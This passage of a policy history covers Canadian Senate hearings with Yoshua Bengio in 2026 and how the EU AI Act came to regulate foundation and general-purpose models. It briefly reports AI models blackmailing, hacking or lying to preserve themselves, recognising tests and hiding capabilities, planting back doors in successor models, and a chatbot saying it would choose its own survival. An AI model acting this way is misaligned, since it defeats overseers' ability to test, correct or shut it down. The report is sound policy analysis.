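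In 2024 he had given MPs his own estimate, that superhuman AI might come within 20 years and possibly within the next few. The outer limit he gave in 2026 was half as long, but he was reporting other people's forecasts and declined to pick one. He gave no odds on either occasion. No senator asked about the 20-year figure, and neither did Ste-Marie, DeRidder or O'Rourke at the industry committee, so Parliament did not learn whether he had changed his mind.

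He gave the senators a reason to take the short end of the range seriously. All the leading companies, he said, were trying to use AI to design the next generation of AI, which would speed up progress. People might then end up with systems that no human had designed or understood. An AI in that chain with goals its makers didn't want could also plant hidden back doors that made its successors harder to control.

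Senators who rely on the French text of the bilingual committee *Evidence* (2026) for 12 March will read a rather different answer. The translation changes "agnostic" to something closer to "sceptical" and turns Bengio's definition of superintelligence into a claim that AI already outperforms every human at most tasks.

His evidence on loss of control had changed more than his dates had. In 2024 he mentioned self-replication as a capability to watch for. Now he cited experiments in which several models had been willing to blackmail people, hack computers or lie to preserve themselves. He also said that in the previous few months, companies had found that their most advanced models appeared to detect when they were being tested and to adjust their behaviour. A model could therefore hide a dangerous ability, which made the companies' safety checks unreliable. He didn't say how often any of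 this happened or how artificial the experiments were, and senators didn't ask.

That finding also makes his main remedy harder to carry out. Bengio told Senator Dawn Arnold that companies should have to test for dangerous capabilities, and shouldn't be allowed to deploy a system without strong scientific assurance that it was safe. If models can recognise a test, passing one is weak assurance. He put some hope in LawZero, a non-profit he had launched to develop AI without hidden goals, but its work is still research that regulators can't use yet. In the meantime, his standard, taken literally, might keep the most capable models off the market.

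His legislative requests had become simpler. In 2024 he wanted a register of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In 2026 his first priority was transparency, which meant requiring companies to evaluate their risks and report them to the government. His second was a regulator that could stop companies when the risk passed a threshold. He no longer specified a number for the threshold. He had less reason to without a bill to amend, and he could now refer legislators to Europe's code and California's law, SB 53.

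He also spent far more time on international politics. He said American companies could withhold their products if Canada acted alone, so Canada should work with perhaps a dozen other countries. He listed most of Europe, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand as possible partners, and eventually Brazil and India.

Senator Yuen Pau Woo asked about enforcement. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had risk committees whose members didn't understand the products they were approving, and he doubted that AI regulators would do better. Bengio said the situation with AI was worse, because even its makers couldn't easily predict how it would behave. When the chair, Rosemary Moodie, asked whether the government had enough expertise to enforce testing rules, Bengio said no. He thought demand from governments would encourage more people to train for the work, as Europe's law had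 started to do. Other senators asked mainly about children, older people and Canadian sovereignty.

A witness also told a Senate committee that the government should ban the development of superintelligence to prevent human extinction and the erosion of democracy, according to The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (20 April 2026). This was probably not the social affairs committee, since it held no AI hearings between 25 March and 30 April.

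### The Senate's interim report and the government's plans

The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology held six meetings, on 25 and 26 February, 12 and 25 March, 30 April and 6 May, and heard 29 witnesses. It completed an interim report after 10 June 2026. The senators wrote that "many experts", including inventors of critical AI technologies, had warned them of an existential threat to humanity from AI approaching superintelligence. Australian senators had earlier omitted extinction from their chapter on risks.

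The supporting note cites four sources for "many experts", which is less support than the phrase suggests. It quotes Hinton, who said "I think we're toast" if nobody finds a solution in time, as well as Tessari L'Allié and a written submission from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The fourth source, an executive at Bell Canada's cybersecurity company, said only that developers considered some systems too powerful or unpredictable to release widely. The senators didn't say how likely they thought the threat was. They also left Bengio's range of dates out of the main text and defined superintelligence as "hypothetical".

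The closest of the senators' seven recommendations is the fifth, which calls for a comprehensive legal framework "urgently". The framework would require rigorous testing before deployment, set up an independent regulator and follow the precautionary principle, under which a government acts to prevent serious or irreversible harm without waiting for scientific certainty. Bengio had raised that principle, though in answer to a question about children. The senators' summary of the testing proposals gives "particular attention to chatbots", so they may have been thinking of the chatbots that teenagers talk to as much as of rogue AI.

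A law of this kind could cover dangerous frontier models, but the senators recommended nothing specifically about superintelligence. They listed global governance and emergency planning for it as topics for future study. Given that they had held only six meetings, this was more a postponement than a rejection.

At about the same time, the government published its own plans. On 4 June 2026 it released a national strategy, *AI for All*, which included a commitment to work with other countries on safe AI. On 10 June it introduced Bill C-34, which would restrict social media for people under 16, place duties on chatbot services and create a Digital Safety Commission. The senators welcomed both but noted that the government had developed the strategy separately from their study, and that the bill was not a general AI law. Neither was a reply to their recommendations, and the bill's duties for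 chatbots deal with harmful content rather than loss of control.

Other committees had narrower aims or had not finished. In April 2026 the House heritage committee asked the government to require clear labels on AI-generated content, as CFJC Today's *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says* (2026) reports. The industry committee held its last AI meeting on 16 June and planned to report after the House returned in the autumn, according to Giuliani (2026), writing for Mines Action Canada. The Senate social affairs committee had until 31 December 2026 to produce its final report and still hoped to question Solomon about the strategy before then.

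## The European Parliament's 2023 position on foundation models

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position that would put legal duties on the developer of every foundation model, meaning a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Developers would have to look for risks throughout development, test their models and register them before release. Members did not name extinction among the risks, and they applied the same duties to all foundation models regardless of capability. The Parliament still had to negotiate the final law with the member states' governments.

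### A law built around uses

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU member states' governments adopted their own version in December 2022, according to Chambers' *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Commission's proposal classified AI systems by their intended use. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of certain regulated products or its purpose was on a list covering areas such as education and employment.

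A scheme like this has no clear place for a model with thousands of possible purposes, as Australia's senators later found. If a recruitment firm built a tool for ranking job applicants on somebody else's language model, the tool would be high-risk and the firm would be responsible for it, including for training data it had never seen. The company that trained the model would have few duties. The Commission's wording, which the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023) prints next to the members' amendments, asked suppliers of pre-trained models only to cooperate "as appropriate".

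The Commission could add uses to the list later, but only within the eight areas it had already chosen. A chatbot that gave good advice on making a pathogen would probably have stayed off the list, however dangerous it was.

EU governments wrote rules for general-purpose systems in December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out. In Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), a letter to the members negotiating the act, the policy researcher Maximilian Gahntz objected that these rules let developers escape responsibility by attaching a standard disclaimer that ruled out high-risk uses.

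The Parliament was slower, which proved useful. Its two rapporteurs were Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’* covers the committee debate on their first report, about six months before ChatGPT. As the headline suggests, the debate was still mainly about which uses to regulate. Members then negotiated over some 3,300 amendments, according to the count Margrethe Vestager of the Commission gave in the plenary debate (European Parliament, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023).

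They were therefore still at work when ChatGPT became famous. Fox News (2023) reported that a committee vote planned for April was delayed after a meeting about the disruption ChatGPT had caused. In June, Tudorache told the plenary that he was proud of the Parliament's "foresight" in preparing rules for AI, then said that generative AI had taken him "by surprise and by storm", which better explains the timing.

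### The members' letter of April 2023

Twelve members of the European Parliament published an open letter on "very powerful AI" on 17 April 2023. They were the two rapporteurs, eight shadow rapporteurs who negotiated for their political groups, and two members responsible for other committees' opinions on the act. They came from five groups, ranging from the Greens to the conservative ECR. Nobody from The Left or the nationalist ID group signed. Because the signatories would write the Parliament's text, their promises carried more weight than those in an ordinary petition.

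They shared "some of the concerns" in the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of 22 March but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They did not say which statements, so it is unclear whether they doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe or only disliked the letter's wording.

The members also said they agreed with the letter's "core message", which they took to be that AI needed "significant political attention". This overstated their agreement, since they did not endorse the pause, the letter's main request.

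They did share a mild version of the worry about control. They wrote that inaction could widen the gap between the development of AI and "our ability to steer it", and they asked laboratories to keep control of how their systems evolved. They gave no date or probability for a loss of control and did not describe how it might happen.

In the letter, the MEPs' main commitment was to write rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" into the AI Act, which until then had covered particular high-risk uses. They also asked Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and President Biden to convene a world summit on governing very powerful AI. They asked democracies to consider systems of oversight, and other countries to show restraint. The Bletchley summit that November was roughly the meeting they wanted, though the United Kingdom hosted it.

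When the members promised to write rules, drafting was already well under way. An internal paper, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), has a file name dated 14 April, three days before their letter came out. It contains a nearly complete Article 28b, the article on foundation models that the Parliament later adopted, and marks in blue the changes from an earlier version. Drafting may have begun before or just after the pause letter.

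### Who was pressing the members

Canadian MPs questioned Yoshua Bengio and Jérémie Harris in public, and the transcripts show what each man asked for. The people who influenced Article 28b are harder to identify. The 12 members mentioned no hearing or witness in their letter, and the only outside document they discussed was the pause letter.

The Future of Life Institute had therefore got the members' attention, and it may also have influenced one detail of the text. The pause letter called for governments to track computing power, and the draft of 14 April would have required a new EU office to record "large training runs", meaning training that needs a very large amount of computing. The similarity suggests influence but doesn't establish it, because training compute was already a common idea among researchers, and the members could have got it from almost any of them.

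A second group of experts wrote a brief on general-purpose AI, with five considerations for the members. According to Gahntz, more than 60 experts and 12 institutions signed it, including Mozilla. He described its concern as "inherent risks to people's rights and safety", which is broader than the pause letter's focus on the most powerful systems. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) reported that the members published their letter after prominent experts had called for a wider AI Act. That sequence is consistent with the experts having influenced the members, but the unpublished draft weakens this interpretation.

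In the same week, on 19 April, Amnesty International (2023) and its partners published an open statement calling on the Parliament to protect human rights in the act.

Companies' influence is less well documented. Benifei told the plenary that people had warned him the rules would slow innovation and make Europe uncompetitive, and that many of them now agreed rules were necessary. He promised to resist attempts by large companies or governments to dilute the act. The industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, made a similar promise about private interests. Neither man named a company or a clause, so their speeches show that they were concerned about lobbying but not what it changed.

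Much of the persuasion probably took place in private negotiations between the groups. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who signed the April letter, said she had spent a year and a half and hundreds of hours negotiating. Comparing the April draft with the article adopted in June gives some idea of what happened in those talks.

| Subject | Draft of 14 April | Article 28b as adopted |
|---|---|---|
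| Independent experts | Developers must involve them in reducing risks and evaluating models | Their involvement is an example of a suitable method |
| Business customers | Developers must collect identity documents and make random checks on how customers use the model | No such duty |
| Serious incidents | Developers must notify the national authority | No such duty |
| Energy | No duty | Developers must reduce energy use and waste once standards exist |
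| Copyright | Developers must disclose their use of protected training data | Developers must publish a detailed summary |

The loss of the customer checks and incident notices matters most for catastrophic risk, because both would have helped authorities notice somebody misusing a model after its release. Developers who sold access to their models had an obvious reason to object to collecting identity documents. But privacy campaigners and people who publish models for free download might have objected too, so the deletion doesn't show whose argument won.

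### Article 28b duty by duty

The Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees approved the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. The plenary approved it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* called the new duties perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts.

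A developer had to comply before putting a foundation model on the market or into service, whether it sold the model, offered it over the internet, built it into a product or gave it away. However, members exempted research and testing done before a system went on the market. Like the Canadian amendments of November 2023, these rules left a gap for models kept on a company's own servers.

The Parliament's text required developers to show that they had identified and reduced "reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They had to do this before and throughout development, and document any risks they could not remove. The text defined risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, so a developer applying this definition could not ignore a small chance of mass death.

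The word "foreseeable" is more of a problem, because if Harris was right that nobody can predict what a larger model will do, some of the most serious dangers would fall outside the duty. The paragraph also sets no threshold for how large a remaining risk must be before the developer has to withhold the model.

**Data governance.** Developers could use only datasets that they had managed properly, which included checking whether the sources were suitable and whether the data was biased. These checks mostly concern discrimination and error, but they could also help a developer find hazardous material in the training data.

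Under the Parliament's position, foundation models would have had to reach "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Developers would have had to assess this by suitable methods, such as extensive testing and evaluations involving independent experts.

Corrigibility is a term from AI safety research for a system that lets people correct it or switch it off. It is the closest the article comes to loss of control, and it was an unusual word in a draft law of 2023. Members did not define it in the article, so whoever wrote the technical standards could have read it as a test of whether a model resists shutdown or as a requirement that engineers be able to fix its mistakes. The term was already in the April draft, so it did not come from the extinction statement of 30 May.

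Developers would have to design models to use less energy and fewer resources, and include ways to measure consumption. The duty to reduce use would apply only once the relevant standards were published.

Parliament's position required developers of foundation models to give companies building on those models extensive technical documents and intelligible instructions. A recruitment firm, for example, can't explain its tool without knowing how the underlying model works. Developers also had to keep the documents available to national authorities for ten years and run a quality management system to check their own compliance.

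Parliament's position required developers to register each foundation model in an EU database. In the April draft, the entry would have included the computing power and time used for training, the results of internal and external tests, and any remaining risks and why the developer could not reduce them. The register would have covered more models than the one Bengio later proposed in Canada, but it would have given the authorities less warning, because developers could have waited until just before release to register.

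Under Parliament's position, developers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, had three more duties. They had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The duty to build in safeguards could cover instructions for a weapon if EU or national law prohibited them, but the members who explained this duty to the plenary did not discuss such instructions.

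Article 28b does not mention extinction, catastrophic risk or loss of control. The explanatory passages come a little closer to these subjects, referring to developers gaining "sufficient technical understanding and control over the model".

Article 28b also has no tier for the most capable models, and it placed no extra duties on developers carrying out the "large training runs" mentioned in the April draft. Parliament's text only had the new AI Office monitor these runs. The office would issue guidelines on how much computing counted as large, record the runs it knew about, and report every year on foundation models and ways of dealing with their risks. The final act does attach consequences to a computing threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains.

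The rapporteurs presented all this to the plenary without mentioning corrigibility or large training runs, so members who followed only these speeches would not have known they were voting for a rule on whether people could correct an AI. Benifei said the chapter on systems like ChatGPT would provide transparency and reduce the risks of discrimination and illegal content. Tudorache said members wanted the models to be safe for the companies and individuals who relied on them, and then spoke about content and copyright.

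### Objections from small developers

The Effective Altruism Forum post *The EU AI Act needs a definition of high-risk foundation* argued that the duties could apply even to old and fairly weak models such as GPT-J and T5. The author also feared that someone who adapted an existing model might count as the provider of a new one and take on all the same duties, even if they gave it away. Fines could reach €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover. The author predicted the end of European AI start-ups and open-source projects, but acknowledged writing quickly and without expertise in EU law.

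Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat MEP who signed the April letter, had raised similar worries in the plenary. He said that some of the proposals came from fear, and that small firms and start-ups needed more exemptions from expensive digital laws. Gahntz wanted lighter duties for developers of open-source AI, particularly small community projects, and said he was not asking for relief for Mozilla's own commercial activities.

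Svenja Hahn, the German liberal who negotiated for the Renew group, said members had chosen quality standards for general-purpose AI to avoid banning it or classifying all of it as high-risk. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) noted that Article 28b applied to providers and not to users. In *The truth about the EU AI Act and foundation models*, Bjarnason thought a developer who adapted a model for a specialised purpose would probably be fine if the original provider had complied.

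Most small companies rent or adapt a large model instead of training one, so this answers the most alarming version of the complaint. But the three extra duties also applied to anyone who turned a foundation model into a generative system. A start-up making an image generator from an existing model could not leave all the duties to the original developer.

The reply to open-source developers was weaker. Karen Melchior, a Danish liberal, told the plenary that her committee had made sure they could experiment "without being buried in paperwork", but the exemption the Parliament adopted for open-source components explicitly excludes foundation models. Melchior didn't make the safety argument for excluding them, which is that anyone can copy an open model and its developer can't take it back.

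### Too weak on the largest models

The Effective Altruism Forum post also criticised the text for treating all foundation models alike, and called for it to concentrate on models above certain thresholds of capability and risk. Such thresholds would have partly met both complaints, with lighter duties for a university's small model and heavier ones for the successor to GPT-4.

Gahntz made a related criticism of the definition of a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale". The amount of data is only one measure of a model's power. The number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) also matters, and the two together determine the training compute. Members had also not specified how much data counted as "at scale".

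He also had doubts about how anyone would check compliance. Existing benchmarks covered only some of the risks, went out of date quickly, and often came from the same companies whose models they measured. Because members hadn't specified what made an expert independent, he feared that outside review would become a "performative check-box exercise". He seems to have thought the article required outside experts, but the final wording only offers them as one example of a suitable method, so if anything he understated the problem.

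In the explanatory passages, the Parliament's members justified relying on developers' own tests on the grounds that few people had the expertise to assess foundation models and that methods for outside auditing were still in development. They expected companies' internal evaluations to provide part of the assessment, and told the Commission and the AI Office to keep reviewing the rules. This reasonably explains why they didn't require a full external audit in 2023. It doesn't explain why they asked for no more testing of the strongest models than of the weakest, since a shortage of time and expertise is a reason to start with the models that could do the most damage.

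Several speakers also still favored regulating uses. Hahn said that opportunity and risk always lay in the application. Vestager praised the Parliament for its work on general-purpose AI, then called a focus on how people use technology the "future-proof" approach. If all the risk lies in the application, there is little reason to test a model before it is applied. Gahntz disagreed, arguing that the original developers were best placed to deal with certain risks, and were sometimes the only ones who could.

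### Future risks and present harms

Benifei, who helped write the act, opened the plenary debate by complaining that talk of extinction distracts from existing harm. He described repeated alarms about sentient algorithms wiping out humanity, often from "the same Big Tech" companies that feared what they had created. He said Europe had meanwhile worked on existing risks rather than futuristic ones. He spoke two weeks after the release of the extinction statement, whose signatories included company leaders.

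Benifei was setting priorities and gave no reason for thinking the futuristic risks were unlikely. His dismissal of them is somewhat at odds with a text that asked developers to make their models corrigible. He also sounded more alarmed about the technology than about the forecasts. In the S&D Group's *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*, he called ChatGPT "a wake-up call" about AI's potential risks.

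Milan Uhrík, a Slovak member who belonged to no political group, took the opposite view in the same debate. He said he had worked on programming AI during his doctorate, and argued that members should take scientists' warnings seriously. As an example, he described a student who asked a Microsoft chatbot whether it would choose its own survival or a person's, and the chatbot answered that it would choose its own. A chatbot's answer to a provocative question is poor evidence of what a system would do. Uhrík moved on quickly to car accidents, jobs, military uses and mass surveillance.

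Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian conservative who had signed the April letter, wanted to address "the existing and looming concerns" together. Article 28b did so to some extent by requiring the same developer to check for both biased data and dangerous behaviour.

There was little sign that future risks had crowded out present ones. Kateřina Konečná of The Left complained that the act would not automatically treat AI used in hiring and dismissals as high-risk, and that employers could monitor workers without their consent. She objected to a new test under which the listed uses counted as high-risk only if they posed a significant risk of harm, and did not blame concern about extinction. Tudorache reported "overwhelming consensus" among the groups on foundation models, while the sharper exchanges in the opening speeches were about facial recognition. The centre-right EPP wanted to let police use it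 in public to find missing children and prevent terrorist attacks, and Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian social democrat, accused the EPP of making the agreed bans meaningless.

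## How systemic risk entered the final EU AI Act

On 13 September 2023, three months after the Parliament's vote on foundation models, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), read the extinction statement to members in full in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*. She attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" and gave it as an example of the "very real threats" from AI. Brando Benifei had told the Parliament in June that talk of extinction was a distraction.

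Von der Leyen didn't say how AI might cause extinction, how likely that was or when it might happen. She asked members to finish the AI Act quickly, proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the one that reports on climate science, and said companies would be asked to follow the act's principles before it came into force. She also offered start-ups time on Europe's supercomputers to train their models. The offer came a minute after her warning about extinction and seemed at odds with it, though few start-ups were near the frontier.

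None of the seven group leaders who replied addressed the quotation, according to the verbatim record of the European Parliament (2023). Manfred Weber of the centre-right EPP mentioned AI once, as a field in which Europe should unite its best minds. Iratxe García, for the social democrats, put reindustrialisation first, as EU Reporter (2023) noted. Philippe Lamberts of the Greens spoke about survival in relation to the climate. Later in the debate, Jordan Bardella of the nationalist ID group included AI in a list of modern uncertainties, and Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese social democrat, wanted the AI Act finished as soon as possible.

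In her reply to the group leaders, von der Leyen talked about the rule of law, defence and the climate. The leaders had neither questioned nor endorsed the claim about extinction. Her speech had covered many subjects, from wind power to Ukraine, so their silence isn't much evidence of what they thought about it.

### Closed negotiations, October to December 2023

The Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states' governments) and the Commission reached the decisions about frontier models through negotiations. Agence Europe's *MEPs call on Commission to involve Parliament in work on global rules* dates the start of these negotiations to 14 June, the day of the plenary vote. Nobody published transcripts, so most of what outsiders know comes from drafts and press reports.

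The governments had focused on high-risk uses, while the Parliament, in Article 28b, had focused on the underlying model. Spain, which held the Council's presidency, had to find a compromise. In October it proposed tiers, with light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most capable.

France, Germany and Italy objected in November. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, and argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology. France and Germany also had a commercial reason to keep the rules light, because each had a young company building large models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The Parliament's negotiators refused to accept codes of conduct in place of law, and walked out of a technical meeting on 10 November.

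In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Philipp Hacker (2023), a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), made the economic case for the Parliament's side. He argued that if the law exempts the model, every company that builds on it has to deal with the same fault separately, which costs more than fixing it once at the source. He cited a study by The Future Society, a non-profit, which estimated compliance at roughly 1% of total development costs for fairly advanced models. That was a forecast about rules nobody had yet applied, but it would have to be far too low to support the claim that the rules would ruin Mistral.

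The Spanish presidency presented a merged text to governments on 28 November in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The text replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and created a separate class of models "with systemic risk". The presidency assured governments that the obligations were "very limited". A later draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, has a file date of 6 December, the day the final round of negotiations began.

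| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Spanish draft, 28 November | Draft of 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size at which heavier duties start | No tiers | 10^26 operations, or 10,000 business users | 10^25 operations |
| Evaluating the model | All foundation models | All general-purpose models | Systemic-risk models |
| Adversarial testing | One possible part of testing | No specific duty | Systemic-risk models |
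| Reporting serious incidents | No duty | Systemic-risk models | Systemic-risk models |
| Corrigibility | All foundation models | No duty | No duty |
| Energy | Reduce use once standards exist | Possible addition to codes | Report consumption |
| Changing the threshold | No threshold | Commission, supervised by governments | Commission, subject to veto by Parliament or governments |

The first figure in the Spanish draft, 10^26, matched the one in President Biden's executive order of the previous month. Lowering it to 10^25 brought more models under the heavier rules. The last row of the table was also a gain for the Parliament. The presidency had told governments that it intended to insist on the procedure that gave them more control but would probably have to concede in some places, and by 6 December it had conceded on this point.

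The negotiators settled the rules on general-purpose models in the first 22 hours of a session that lasted more than 37, and announced a deal on the whole act shortly before midnight on 8 December. Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach to foundation models "seems to have prevailed", while the governments did better on police use of facial recognition. The deal included the codes that France, Germany and Italy had wanted, but as a way of complying with the law rather than a replacement for it.

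That verdict is fair on whether there would be binding rules, but more doubtful on their content. The Parliament contributed the idea of regulating the model itself, the duty to look for and reduce risks, the technical documents for downstream companies, and the public summary of training data. But it had wanted risk checks on every foundation model. Hacker complained that providers of models below the threshold now had few duties beyond transparency and copyright, which he called "extremely toothless". The final Act also dropped the duty to make models corrigible.

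The category of systemic risk, the compute threshold and the company's right to contest its classification were new. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis published soon after the deal, traces the tiers to the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on very large online platforms, and traces the right to contest classification to the Digital Markets Act. The analysis credits the compute threshold to a research centre on AI governance and points to a prominent July 2023 paper that had suggested 10^26 operations as a simple test for potentially dangerous models.

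AI safety research reached the law, though probably more through papers and private meetings than through anything said in the chamber. The duty to report serious incidents, which the Parliament had dropped from its draft, came back in November, but only for the largest models.

### What counts as a systemic risk

The Parliament approved the final act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force that August. Under the act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale, for instance through the many products built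 on one model.

The final wording joins reach and harmful effects with "or", whereas the draft of 6 December required both. A model with a few hundred customers, one of whom could use it to design a pathogen, would have fitted the draft wording badly but fits the final wording much better.

Because capabilities are hard to measure in the abstract, the act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) to train it. The figure is a total for the whole of training, although Agence Europe described it as a computing speed.

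A standard approximation for the total is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text a model learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

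6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the threshold. Meta would have crossed it after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through training, and could have worked this out before training began. Under the Spanish presidency's figure of 10^26, the same model would have reached 38% of the limit, and the presumption based on compute would not have applied. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same data would take about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold the EU chose.

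A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission isn't convinced, the classification stands.

The Commission can also classify a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider the model's number of parameters, training data, benchmark results, kinds of input and output, and number of users. The Spanish draft's test of 10,000 business users remains as one sign of a large effect on the market.

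Classification brings four extra duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

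The Commission publishes a list of the models it has classified. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the ordinary documentation requirements, but not from these four duties.

### Objections to counting compute

A fixed computing threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^25 operations, so the threshold catches models that are no longer remarkable. It also misses models that would once have needed a supercomputer, because better training methods produce the same abilities with less computing. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* noted in late 2023 that smaller models with more and better data were already outperforming larger ones, and expected the threshold to "decay over time".

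Hacker thought from the start that the 10^25 FLOP threshold was too high. As far as he knew, only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. He wanted 10^24, which would have included GPT-3.5 and the early versions of Claude and Bard, because he believed models of that size already carried risks from malware and from biological or chemical terrorism. He would also have prohibited the open release of models at around 10^23, since users can remove the safeguards from models they download. The negotiators had considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26, a range so wide that their choice can't have rested on much settled science.

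Compute is also a rough guide to danger. One of Good Ancestors' examples in New South Wales was a system that designed lethal molecules. It was a specialised tool, so the rules on general-purpose models wouldn't cover it at any size. The compute count also leaves out computing done after training, as Jean-François Gagné pointed out to Canadian MPs.

A related problem is that the definition requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, yet most of the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4 had already appeared in smaller models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* called the definitions tautological and expected companies to exploit the ambiguity when contesting their classification. Companies could also contest it because the standard for "high-impact" capabilities rises as the leading models improve, while the 10^25 compute threshold is fixed. A developer whose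 model exceeds the threshold but is two years behind the leaders has a decent argument that its capabilities no longer match the most advanced.

The threshold is defensible because it only has to be a first filter. A company can calculate the figure in advance, and a regulator can check it against electricity and chip use without trusting a test of what the model can do. This advantage has grown since 2023. Bengio later told Canadian senators that the most advanced models appeared to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. A developer can contest the result if the filter catches a harmless model, and the Commission can intervene if it misses a dangerous one. The Commission can also change the threshold without reopening the act.

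This is a good argument for having a threshold but a weaker one for relying on it, because the Commission can classify a small, dangerous model only if somebody has noticed it, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to run the tests that would reveal the danger.

### Weapons and loss of control

The act's recitals, explanatory passages that guide interpretation but create no duties of their own, describe the dangers the drafters had in mind. The articles mention neither extinction nor loss of control. The recital on systemic risk, which was already in the draft of 6 December, refers to models that lower the barriers to developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, interfere with critical infrastructure, copy themselves or train other models. It also lists bias, disinformation and threats to privacy, and does not rank the risks.

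The recital also refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That phrase comes word for word from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had published five weeks earlier, though the recital credits only "international approaches" in general terms. The match is unusually clear evidence that a text agreed by governments at a summit shaped the law. No one can show the same for the sentence von der Leyen read out in September. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* suggests that the wider argument over existential risk also helped shape the Act, but it cites no clause as proof.

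The worst chain of events described in the recital could affect "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". By December, the drafters were describing harm on a much smaller scale than the end of humanity, which members had heard about in September. An official could still treat a larger catastrophe as a systemic risk, because the definition covers harm to "society as a whole", but the text doesn't encourage anyone to plan for one.

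The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is much more direct. Independent experts wrote it under the Commission's supervision. Its safety and security chapter requires developers of systemic-risk models to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The code uses "loss of control" in much the same sense as the witnesses in Canberra and Ottawa, and lists deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed among the possible sources.

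A company that signs this chapter has to decide in advance how much of each risk it will accept, and explain why. If a model exceeds that level, the company must reduce the risk or hold the model back. It generally has to bring in outside evaluators, which the act itself doesn't require. It also has five days to report a serious security breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's control. Each company proposes its own limits, which is an obvious weakness, although the Commission can challenge them.

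Yoshua Bengio chaired the group that drafted the measures for reducing these risks in Europe's code, which he later recommended to Canadian MPs. His is the clearest case in these years of a scientist who warned legislators about catastrophe and then helped write the rules, but he did so at the Commission's invitation, after the Parliament had finished its work on the act.

The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission in some other way that it meets them.

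Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, access and evaluate a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can restrict a model, take it off the EU market or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With these powers, the Commission is close to the kind of regulator Bengio asked the Canadian Senate for in 2026.

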